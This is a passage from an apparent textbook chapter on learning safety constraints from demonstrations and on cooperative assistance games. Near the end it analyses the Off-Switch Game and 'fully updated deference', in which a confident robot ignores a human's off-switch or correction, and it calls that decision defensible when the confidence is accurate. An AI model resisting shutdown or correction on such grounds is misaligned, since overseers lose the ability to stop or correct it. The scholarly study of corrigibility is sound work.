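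Exact transfer, which now covers new budgets as well as new dynamics, still requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that restricting the reward to suitable features can identify it this precisely. Features are suitable if no nonzero reward built from them equals potential shaping plus a weighted sum of the costs. A designer who knows the dynamics and the costs can check this with a rank test.

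An experiment tested the idea on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas and small budgets for entering them. Reward features covering only the 20 boundary cells passed the rank test, while features covering all 36 cells failed it. Every learner received the teacher's exact occupancy measure. The table shows the loss in the teacher's objective, which includes the entropy term.

| Method | Reward features | Loss with the original limits | Loss after removing the limits |
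|---|---|---|---|
| IRL that includes the limits | Boundary cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| IRL that includes the limits | All cells | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| IRL that ignores the limits | Boundary cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| IRL that ignores the limits | All cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

When the learner ignored the limits, it did badly from the start with the boundary features, because there were too few of them to imitate the limits' effect. With features for every cell, it reproduced the teacher's caution almost perfectly while the limits applied, but it lost the most once they were gone because it had built that caution into the reward.

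## Learning safety limits from safe demonstrations

People seldom write down all the limits they respect, but they reveal some of them by the better-paid options they pass up. Suppose the learner knows the reward in the route problem and sees a driver take the slow lane on every trip. The driver earns 0.684 each time, although the back road would have earned 0.855. Unless the driver is making a mistake, something must forbid the back road. Most methods for learning limits rest on this inference. They differ mainly in what other information they require, such as the teacher's reward, the dynamics or how teachers behave in other tasks.

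### Limits that make the demonstrations likely

Scobee and Sastry's method, which assumes a known reward, turns the inference into a likelihood. The teacher is noisy but never does anything forbidden. If C is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, a trajectory τ that avoids C has probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C}$$

and any other trajectory has probability zero. Here r(τ) is the trajectory's return, β is higher for a more careful teacher, and Z_C adds up the numerator over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding something that no demonstration does removes terms from Z_C, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The method starts with nothing forbidden and repeatedly adds the pair that raises the likelihood most.

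With β = 5, which corresponds to the noise level of 0.2 in earlier examples, an unrestricted driver takes the slow lane on 29.6% of trips. Forbidding the fast lane raises that only to 29.8%, while forbidding the back road raises it to 96.8%. The method therefore forbids the back road first. This constraint raises the likelihood of ten slow-lane trips in a row from about five in a million to 72%.

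Forbidding the fast lane as well would raise the figure to 100%, even though the driver had an obvious reason not to use that lane. Banning something the teacher never did cannot lower the likelihood, so the method needs a rule for when to stop adding bans.

Checking pairs one at a time suits small problems with known dynamics. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network ζ(s, a) whose output is near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The learner practises in a simulator to find a good policy under the current limits. The network's parameters θ then move in the direction

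$$\text{average over demonstrations of } \nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau) \;-\; \text{average over the learner's trajectories of } \nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau)$$

where ζ(τ) is the product of the outputs along a trajectory. This raises ζ where the teacher goes and lowers it where only the learner goes. A further term pushes all outputs towards 1, to keep the number of forbidden pairs small. The aim is a hard limit, but the network never outputs exactly 1, so a budget of zero would leave no permitted policy. Anwar and colleagues use a very small budget instead, which makes the limit slightly soft in practice.

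In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto marked tiles of a track. Without demonstrations, it moved back and forth on one tile, but after seeing a teacher drive full laps, it learned to drive them too. In another test, a simulated ant that could move backwards more easily than forwards had to stay out of the region more than 3 units behind its starting point. With the learned limit, it matched the teacher's reward and safety. A variant of imitation learning that added log ζ to the reward did equally well in the ant test.

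The two methods gave different results when the experimenters applied the limits learned from the ant to two other bodies: an ant with two disabled legs, and a simple point robot with the new task of moving in a circle. For the point robot, they relearned the limit from the ant's position alone, since the two bodies have little else in common. Both new learners reached the teacher's level with the limits from Anwar and colleagues' method. With those from the imitation variant, they had no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the limit, which suggests that the variant's limits were too strict.

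### Why one task is often not enough

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain the source of such excess in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. ICRL looks for the cost function that best separates the learner from the teacher. Many learners receive an entropy bonus, so they visit every reachable state at least occasionally. The cost function that best separates them from the teacher then penalizes every state the teacher did not visit.

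This is harmless if the learner repeats the teacher's task. Kim and colleagues prove that if the learner's cost limit is set to the teacher's own cost, the learner gets at least as much reward as the teacher, and any excess in true cost over that limit shrinks towards zero with more rounds of learning. The guarantee holds even if the teacher is suboptimal. But a robot that has only watched someone make toast may conclude that the sink is forbidden, which would prevent it from washing the dishes.

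They address this by pooling demonstrations of several tasks that share the same limits and dynamics but have different, known rewards. Each task has its own policy, but a single cost function must work for all of them. The weight on that cost can still vary between tasks, which avoids the problem with a fixed shared penalty.

They tested this with an ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Ten tasks combined different starting points and goals. Their published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, 36 of which are wall:

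| How the network learned | Open cells it marked as wall (out of 64) |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten networks, one per task, averaged | 16 |
| Ten networks, forbidding what any of them forbids | 33 |
| One network, all ten tasks together | 0 |

All four found every real wall. But the false walls from a single task would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks.

Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but a guarantee of finding the exact cost function requires many more. Kim and colleagues' guarantee needs as many different optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 500 for a grid of 100 cells with five actions. The limit must constrain every one of these policies, and none can be a mixture of the others. Their more practical guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under that assumption, a learner given enough tasks is nearly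 as safe as the teachers on average, though it may still be unsafe in a particular task.

### Unknown rewards and the convex hull

All these methods need to know what each teacher was trying to achieve. A fleet of cars provides plenty of examples of safe driving, but rarely a record of what each driver wanted. Lindner and colleagues designed CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) for this case. It infers what else must be safe from the fact that everything the teachers did was safe, rather than from what they gave up.

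Write f(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π, and suppose each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights φ_j and threshold ξ_j. If policies π₁ and π₂ are both safe, consider any policy whose feature totals are a mixture of theirs, with share λ from the first. Its expected cost is

$$\phi_j \cdot \big(\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\big) = \lambda J_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J_j(\pi_2) \le \lambda \xi_j + (1-\lambda)\xi_j = \xi_j$$

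where J_j(π) is the expected total of cost j. The mixture is therefore safe too. The proof uses neither the rewards nor the dynamics, and the learner doesn't need to know φ_j or ξ_j.

The argument can be applied repeatedly to cover the whole convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains all their feature totals. Each flat side of the hull defines a linear inequality. CoCoRL turns each inequality into a cost function with a threshold, then gives the resulting constrained MDP and the new reward to a standard solver.

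Suppose three drivers share a rule that allows the back road on at most one trip in five.

| Driver's habit | Back-road total | Slow-lane total |
|---|---|---|
| Back road one trip in five, otherwise slow lane | 0.342 | 1.368 |
| Back road one trip in five, otherwise fast lane | 0.342 | 0 |
| Always fast lane | 0 | 0 |

The hull is a triangle with these three points as its corners. Writing b for the back-road total and s for the slow-lane total, its sides are

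$$b \le 0.342, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad s \le 4b$$

The first inequality is the real rule, and the second is true of any policy. The third, which allows at most four slow-lane trips for every back-road trip, arises only from which drivers the learner happened to see.

Suppose the car has a new task with a reward of 0.4 per step in the slow lane and nothing elsewhere. It could safely earn 0.684 by always taking that lane. If it must stay inside the triangle, it can earn at most 0.547, because it has to take the back road on one trip in five and can use the slow lane only on the other four. A fourth driver who always uses the slow lane would add the missing corner, and the hull would then match the true rule exactly.

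Without that driver, the learner cannot safely enlarge the triangle. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy outside the hull, some set of limits allows all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. Here, for example, a second rule might restrict use of the slow lane.

The inferred limits are generally soft, but a hard limit on a recorded feature carries over exactly. If no teacher collides, the collision total is zero throughout the hull, so a learner that stays inside the hull cannot collide.

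In practice the corners are estimates from a finite number of trips, and safety then holds only up to a margin ε. For k teachers, m limits, costs between 0 and 1 and failure probability δ, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

$$n \ge \frac{\log(mk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

trips per teacher are enough. With three drivers, one limit, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 20,000 trips each. Lindner and colleagues print a smaller requirement, but their proof omits a square that the inequality they use calls for.

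### CoCoRL in grids and traffic

The first experiments used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. They tested the learned limits on new rewards of the same kind, on new goals, and under different dynamics (20% of moves were random during learning and none afterwards). Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL was safe in all three settings, unlike methods based on IRL, and its return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew.

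When the dynamics stayed the same, an idealised imitator that picked the demonstrated policy with the highest new reward did exactly as well as CoCoRL, because a reward built from the same features always reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and each corner corresponds to one demonstrated policy. This supports Kim and colleagues' criticism that CoCoRL makes the learner replay old behaviour and may do very badly on new tasks. When the dynamics changed, the old policies collected different feature totals, and the imitator broke the safety limits, while CoCoRL looked for a policy that stayed within them.

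The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. The demonstrations came from a program that optimised for different routes and driving styles under shared limits, including a speed limit and a minimum distance from other cars.

| Test | Learned from | Tested on | CoCoRL | Idealised imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | All three directions | All three directions | Safe, lower return | Safe, higher return |
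| New task | Left and right turns | Going straight on | Safe, much higher return | Much lower return |
| New dynamics | Cautious traffic | Aggressive traffic | Safe | Unsafe |

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. IRL earned decent returns and mostly avoided crashes, which also lower the reward. But it ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit.

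Part of CoCoRL's safety record comes from a fallback in which the car stood still before the junction, for a return of zero. The car did this when the solver found no policy inside the hull, which sometimes happened when the hull was small. Lindner and colleagues checked that the policies the solver did find in the hull were safe. Standing still suits this junction but would be a poor fallback in the fast lane of a motorway.

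The guarantee also assumes that every demonstration is safe. If the demonstrations include one driver who ignores the rule and always takes the back road, with totals of (1.71, 0), the hull expands to include his totals, and the car may take the back road on every trip. Adding more law-abiding drivers would not shrink the hull, because a hull depends only on its extreme points. A method that averages over teachers would reduce the influence of one unsafe driver among a thousand.

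### Learning where failure becomes unavoidable

A limit learned from safe demonstrations may not be the one the teacher had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, such as all states in which a car has hit a tree, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which the car can no longer avoid the tree.

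A teacher avoids failure if and only if they stay out of the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure and the tube contains the failure set. The best policies are therefore the same whether the limit is the failure set or the whole tube, so safe demonstrations can't show which limit the teacher was respecting.

Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal version of constraint learning recovers the tube. The best classifier for telling the learner's states from the teacher's assigns each state the cost

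$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\text{how often an unrestricted learner visits } s}{\text{how often the teacher visits } s}$$

which is infinite wherever the learner goes and the teacher never does. They assume that the teacher is noisy enough to visit every state outside the tube, so the infinite costs cover exactly the tube. Real teachers visit far fewer states, and the method then also forbids some harmless ones. Pooling many tasks reduces this problem.

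They tested the result with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle in about 200 tasks. They used one version of the car that could change speed and direction quickly and a less agile one. For both versions, the learned limit resembled the tube that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. The learned limit was larger for the less agile car, although the obstacle was the same.

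Braking illustrates what this means for a learner with a different body. A car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose the teacher's car has a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² and drives towards a wall. Its tube contains every state in which the wall is nearer than v²/10, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The learner takes this distance to be the limit.

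| Learner's maximum braking (m/s²) | Distance it needs at 20 m/s | Distance the learned limit requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 40 m | Safe only if it plans ahead |
| 5 | 40 m | 40 m | Safe |
| 8 | 25 m | 40 m | Safe but too cautious |

A learner with weaker brakes that only checks whether its current state is permitted will start braking 40 metres from the wall and hit it at about 9 metres per second. If it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, it recognises that braking so late would take it into forbidden states, and starts at 50 metres, the latest point from which it can stop in time. A less agile learner cannot end up too cautious when the teacher's tube lies inside its own, although Qadri and colleagues suggest that less agile learners can. From any state outside its own tube, the learner can stay outside that tube and therefore outside the teacher's smaller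 one.

The third car's better brakes bring it no benefit under the learned limit. It could safely come within 25 metres at that speed, but it has to stay at least 40 metres away. If a task requires it to start 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, the learned limit rules out every policy.

The distinction is easy to miss in experiments because the commonly used simulated bodies can stop or turn almost at once, so the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. This may be one reason the ant's limit transferred so well to the point robot. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a limit from each of several teachers with different dynamics and forbidding only what all of them forbid. In the braking example, that would forbid only the tube of the car with the best brakes. Another option is to define limits on features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as collisions, rather than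 on combinations of speed and distance, whose safety depends on the brakes.

For a learner with the teacher's own dynamics, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it shows when to act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system out of the states that the learned limit marks as unsafe. In four simulated systems, including a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true safety labels.

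### Making unfamiliar states less attractive

In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, presented SafeQIL, which does not produce an explicit limit. A classifier estimates the probability p(s) that a state is one the teacher would visit. The learner knows the task reward r and in effect maximises

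$$p(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\log p(s)$$

If the reward is 1, a familiar state with p = 0.9 is worth 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with p = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages estimating an unfamiliar state's long-run value as higher than that of a matched state in the demonstrations. The learner can still pass through an unfamiliar state on its way back to familiar ones. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, so any limit SafeQIL learns is soft.

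They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including VICRL, a probabilistic form of ICRL. Each entry below gives the reward, then the safety cost. Results for the trained agents are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | No safety method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
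| Drive in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that had no safety method. Papadopoulos and Vouros emphasise its balance of reward and safety, and it avoided VICRL's worst losses of reward. But VICRL had the lower cost in three of the four tasks, and neither method came close to the humans, who had no violations. In the last two tasks, SafeQIL was unsafe and also unsuccessful, with negative reward.

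Removing the cap on long-run values barely changed the average cost in the first task (29.0 without the cap and 34.2 with it), but it made the cost vary much more between seeds. SafeQIL also learns by acting in its environment, so it can break the limits during training.

### Imagined violations instead of real ones

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) addresses that last problem. Its method, CF-KKT, learns a hard limit from safe demonstrations and a known reward, without acting in the environment. It first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, randomly changes the teacher's actions and uses the model to predict what would have happened over the next 24 steps.

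The method keeps an imagined trajectory if it beats the teacher's own actions from the same starting state, according to

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h) + \gamma^H V(x_H)$$

where x_h and u_h are the state and action at step h, H is 24, and V estimates the value of continuing from the last state. Suppose the teacher is optimal and both the model and V are exact. If an imagined trajectory earned more without breaking any limit, the teacher could have followed it and done better, which contradicts the assumption. Every trajectory the method keeps must therefore break a limit somewhere. This is the inference about the slow-lane driver again, now applied to alternatives that nobody had to try.

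In practice the model and V are approximate. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected trajectories against the true limits in five robot tasks, and in each task at least 92% contained a violation. The method doesn't identify which step broke the limit, so it raises the average cost along the whole trajectory. In one task, none of the selected trajectories broke the limit at the first step, while 83% broke it at the last. Some harmless early steps therefore get a higher cost too.

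The second half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. They require that the demonstrations satisfy the learned limit, and that wherever the teacher could have gained reward by changing course slightly, the change would have violated that limit. Each half fails on its own. Using only imagined violations produced a limit that rejected every recorded transition in a separate test dataset, while using only the KKT conditions produced one that was too permissive in four of the five robot tasks.

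The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs a second dataset that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's map of the forbidden area overlapped the true one by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. (The measure divides the area that both maps forbid by the area that either forbids.) A planner then used each map to find routes, and the experimenters measured the share of time it spent in the forbidden area:

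| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even with the true map, the planner sometimes cut corners, so the first column shows how much of the error is its own. In the robot tasks, the measure was the number of steps out of 1,000 that broke the limit, averaged over ten seeds:

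| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

These are large improvements, but the limits were meant never to be broken, and the walker still broke its limit on about 7% of steps. The title's phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the limit. The experimenters then trained the robots' policies on a dataset that may contain violations, after removing the transitions that violated the learned limit.

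The method also depends on having the right reward. When a network trained to predict the reward replaced the known formula, the cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134 steps. Training the network to match the true reward's gradients as well as its values reduced violations to 51 steps, but this requires already knowing the reward.

A designer who knows the form of the limit needs far less data. If the rule is "do not go further back than θ" and only θ is unknown, a simpler version of the method can estimate θ from a single demonstration. The true value was −3 for both the cheetah and the ant. The estimate was −2.98 for the cheetah and −2.05 for the ant, while ICSDICE with the same form of rule gave −3.99 for the ant. Both ant estimates are off by about one unit, but the ICSDICE estimate lets the robot cross the true limit, while the other makes it stop too early.

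## Learners that assist the teacher

If a robot misjudges a limit and stops too early, a teacher standing nearby can wave it on, so the mistake causes little trouble. An assistant always has its teacher nearby. The teacher keeps acting and can correct the assistant, while the assistant tries to raise the teacher's reward by doing things the teacher is not doing.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a robot that watches someone in the morning and could infer by ordinary IRL that the person wants coffee. If the robot adopted that reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of making some for the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. IRL's assumption that people act as if nobody were learning from them is harder to fix, because making a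 cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare beans are.

### A game with one hidden reward

A cooperative IRL (CIRL) game has two players, a human and a robot. It consists of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) with parameter θ. At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. The players then act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. This shared reward alone gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn.

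Games in which two players must coordinate while each holds private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Here the only private information is θ, so the game can be reduced to a problem for a single coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. This problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which has one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. Its states are the pairs (s, θ), so the robot can act optimally using only the visible state s and its current belief about θ.

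The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of values of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. It also drops the assumption that the human is rational.

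In either form, the solution is the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ, but few people will have agreed on policies with their robot in advance.

### Why the best demonstration is not the expert's own choice

A small example in the CIRL paper shows what the human gains by teaching. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

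Suppose θ = 0.49. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice.

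Making two paperclips gives a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, so one of each is better whenever θ is below 51/92. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92. A person acting alone would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. Teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the person's choice in 11% of cases.

The earlier algorithms for teaching a learner with its own limits also favoured demonstrations that were suboptimal for the teacher. In this example the robot has no such limits, and the teacher departs from the optimum only to inform the robot.

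For larger problems with linear rewards, the paper proposes choosing the trajectory τ that maximises

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature total, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect to see from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much the person cares about informing the robot.

The experimenters tested this rule on a navigation grid. A simulated human controlled the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then continued alone from a random position, using maximum entropy IRL. They drew 500 rewards at random and tried each with both kinds of demonstration, in versions with 3 and 10 features. In the optimal demonstration, the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so it learned little about the rest of the grid. In the instructive one, it also visited the second-best area. The instructive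 demonstration gave better results on all three measures: regret, error in the reward weights, and difference in predicted behaviour (F > 962 and p < .0001 throughout). These statistics show that the advantage was very consistent, but not how large it was.

Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately noisy. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different reward functions lead to the same path, so the human cannot show which one is right.

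### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

These examples have one phase for learning and another for acting. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues for merging the two, so that one policy decides both what to find out and what to do. The paper shows that once the designer fixes a model of the human, finding the best assistant again amounts to solving a POMDP, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

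Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a 60% probability to someone wanting coffee and 40% to their wanting tea. It needs one step to boil water and one to brew. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Guessing coffee yields 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 on average, while taking one step to ask first yields 0.729.

Now suppose the person is in the shower for the first step and cannot answer. If the robot does nothing until they come out, it gets 0.656. If it boils the water in the meantime, it gets 0.729 again, because both drinks need hot water. It also has a reason not to use up the last of the milk before it knows the answer. A system that had to finish learning the reward before acting could not use the waiting time this way.

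The robot only needs to know the preferences that affect what it should do. If a person prefers coffee to tea, it should brew coffee, however strong the preference is. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore argue against choosing questions to identify every reward parameter, since many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe an assistant that doesn't infer the goal at all and instead tries to increase the person's ability to control the environment. This suits cases where the designer cannot list the possible goals.

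Asking also assumes that the person knows the answer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering what they like. The person's early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that treats them as settled preferences can misjudge what the person likes.

### Counting surprises across tasks

An assistant that stays with one person will face many tasks, most of them different from those it learned from. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in each task into a known part R, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, and an unknown part θ\* that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a policy for each task. A policy that falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε counts as a surprise, and the person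 then demonstrates what they would have done.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for θ\* and plans with its centre, c. Write x\* and x for the occupancy measures over states of the person's policy and the agent's. After a surprise, the person's policy is better by more than ε under the true reward, but no better under the agent's estimate:

$$(\theta^*+R)\cdot(x^*-x) > \epsilon, \qquad (c+R)\cdot(x^*-x) \le 0$$

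Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes R and leaves (θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) > ε. The true reward therefore lies on a known side of the centre. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

With d unknown entries in θ\*, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes a candidate whose entries are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The total number of surprises is at most

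$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

For entries between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 48 surprises with two unknowns and 1,065 with ten. It grows as d² log(d/ε). Amin and colleagues prove that when the tasks arrive in the worst possible sequence, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises.

This guarantee doesn't require the agent to identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough, and the agent may never learn anything else about θ\*. An unusual task can then lead it to make a mistake years later. The bound limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how bad each one is. That would be a poor guarantee for an agent that acts first and is corrected afterwards. The person checks every proposed policy in the basic version, which is safer but takes more of their time.

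Agents that can choose their own tasks need much less help. Amin and colleagues let the agent offer the person a choice in every state between staying and moving to a reference state worth zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, observes the person's choice, and adjusts the amount by binary search. Seven demonstrations are enough to locate every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. If the person shows single trajectories instead of complete policies, and the agent cannot choose its tasks, the bound on surprises grows by roughly a factor of 1/ε².

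### People who may not be teaching

A robot that expects people to teach can infer more from their actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that watches a person cross a park to learn whether it may use the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching would take the grass to show this. If the robot starts undecided and sees the person take the pavement, it should assign probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden if the person is just walking, and probability 1 if the person is teaching.

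Either assumption can be wrong, and Milli and Dragan prove that one mistake costs more than the other. Write H₀ for a person who acts without regard to the robot and R₀ for the robot that responds best to that person (the literal robot). H₁ is a person who adapts to R₀ by teaching, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. Let U₁₀ be the payoff that H₁ and R₀ share, and label the other pairs in the same way, with the person's number first. Then

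$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. Therefore, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not teaching.

They then used recorded demonstrations from 60 people in small grids with a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could either be safe or subtract 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points another person scored after seeing their demonstration, and this second group tended to visit more of the safe colours and to loop over them.

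As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. But it was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They attribute the rest of the shortfall to other differences between the model and real people.

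Using a model that predicts people better did not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan construct a case where one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but assigns the true goals a lower joint probability (0.125 versus 0.148). (The paper misprints an exponent in its expression for 0.148.) Errors in the model of the teacher therefore matter for assistants too, and how well a model predicts behaviour is not a reliable measure of how well it infers goals.

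### When the assistant stops deferring

The kitchen robot asks because it is unsure what the person wants. Once it is more than 90% sure that the person wants coffee, guessing has a higher expected reward than asking, so it stops asking. Critics of assistance games see this as an example of a general danger they call the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that an assistant has a reason to accept correction only while it thinks it might learn something from it.

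The Off-Switch Game, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes as the same lesson applied to shutdown, makes the condition precise. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. A person can stop it, but misjudges the action with probability q. Acting regardless is worth 2p − 1 on average, while letting the person decide is worth p − q. So the robot lets the person decide only if p < 1 − q, meaning its confidence in the action is lower than the person's reliability. If the person is right 95% of the time, a robot that is 97% sure the action is good will ignore the off-switch.

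This decision is defensible if the 97% is accurate, since the robot would be wrong three times in a hundred and the person five. That reasoning fails when the robot's confidence comes from a bad model. Suppose the learner is watching the earlier driver, who misses his turning on three trips in five, and considers only two explanations. Either he prefers the fast lane or he prefers the back road, and he takes whichever he prefers 60% of the time. If the learner starts with even odds, 100 trips raise the odds for the first explanation, which is wrong, to about 3,300 to 1. If the driver then tells the car to take the back road, and the car treats his instructions as 95% reliable, the odds fall only to 175 to 1 and the car stays on the motorway.

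Two more independent corrections would reverse the robot's conclusion. A designer can therefore preserve some deference by giving every plausible reward a positive probability and treating explicit corrections as much stronger evidence than ordinary behaviour. This fails if the robot's model leaves out the true reward, because no amount of evidence can raise that reward's probability above zero.

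Even a robot that considers the right goal can be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player has one left. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and correctly places a block at the side. If the robot gave A a probability of b beforehand and reads the action literally, its new probability is

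$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the same inference as in the park, with b = ½ giving 2/3. If b is below 1/3, the result is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. Placing the first block on top would not help the person either, because A has no block there. The person therefore cannot get the shape they want, even though they act perfectly and the robot never ruled it out.

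A robot that assumes the person is teaching avoids this. A person who wants B does best to place the top block first, because only B has a top block and even a literal robot will understand. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result when people are perfectly rational, every goal has its own signal, and signalling carries no penalty. They illustrate this with calculations for the block task, without human participants.

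They also answer Milli and Dragan. In their view, a robot that assumes teaching gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block example shows both sides of the argument. Suppose people want A a quarter of the time and the robot knows this. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

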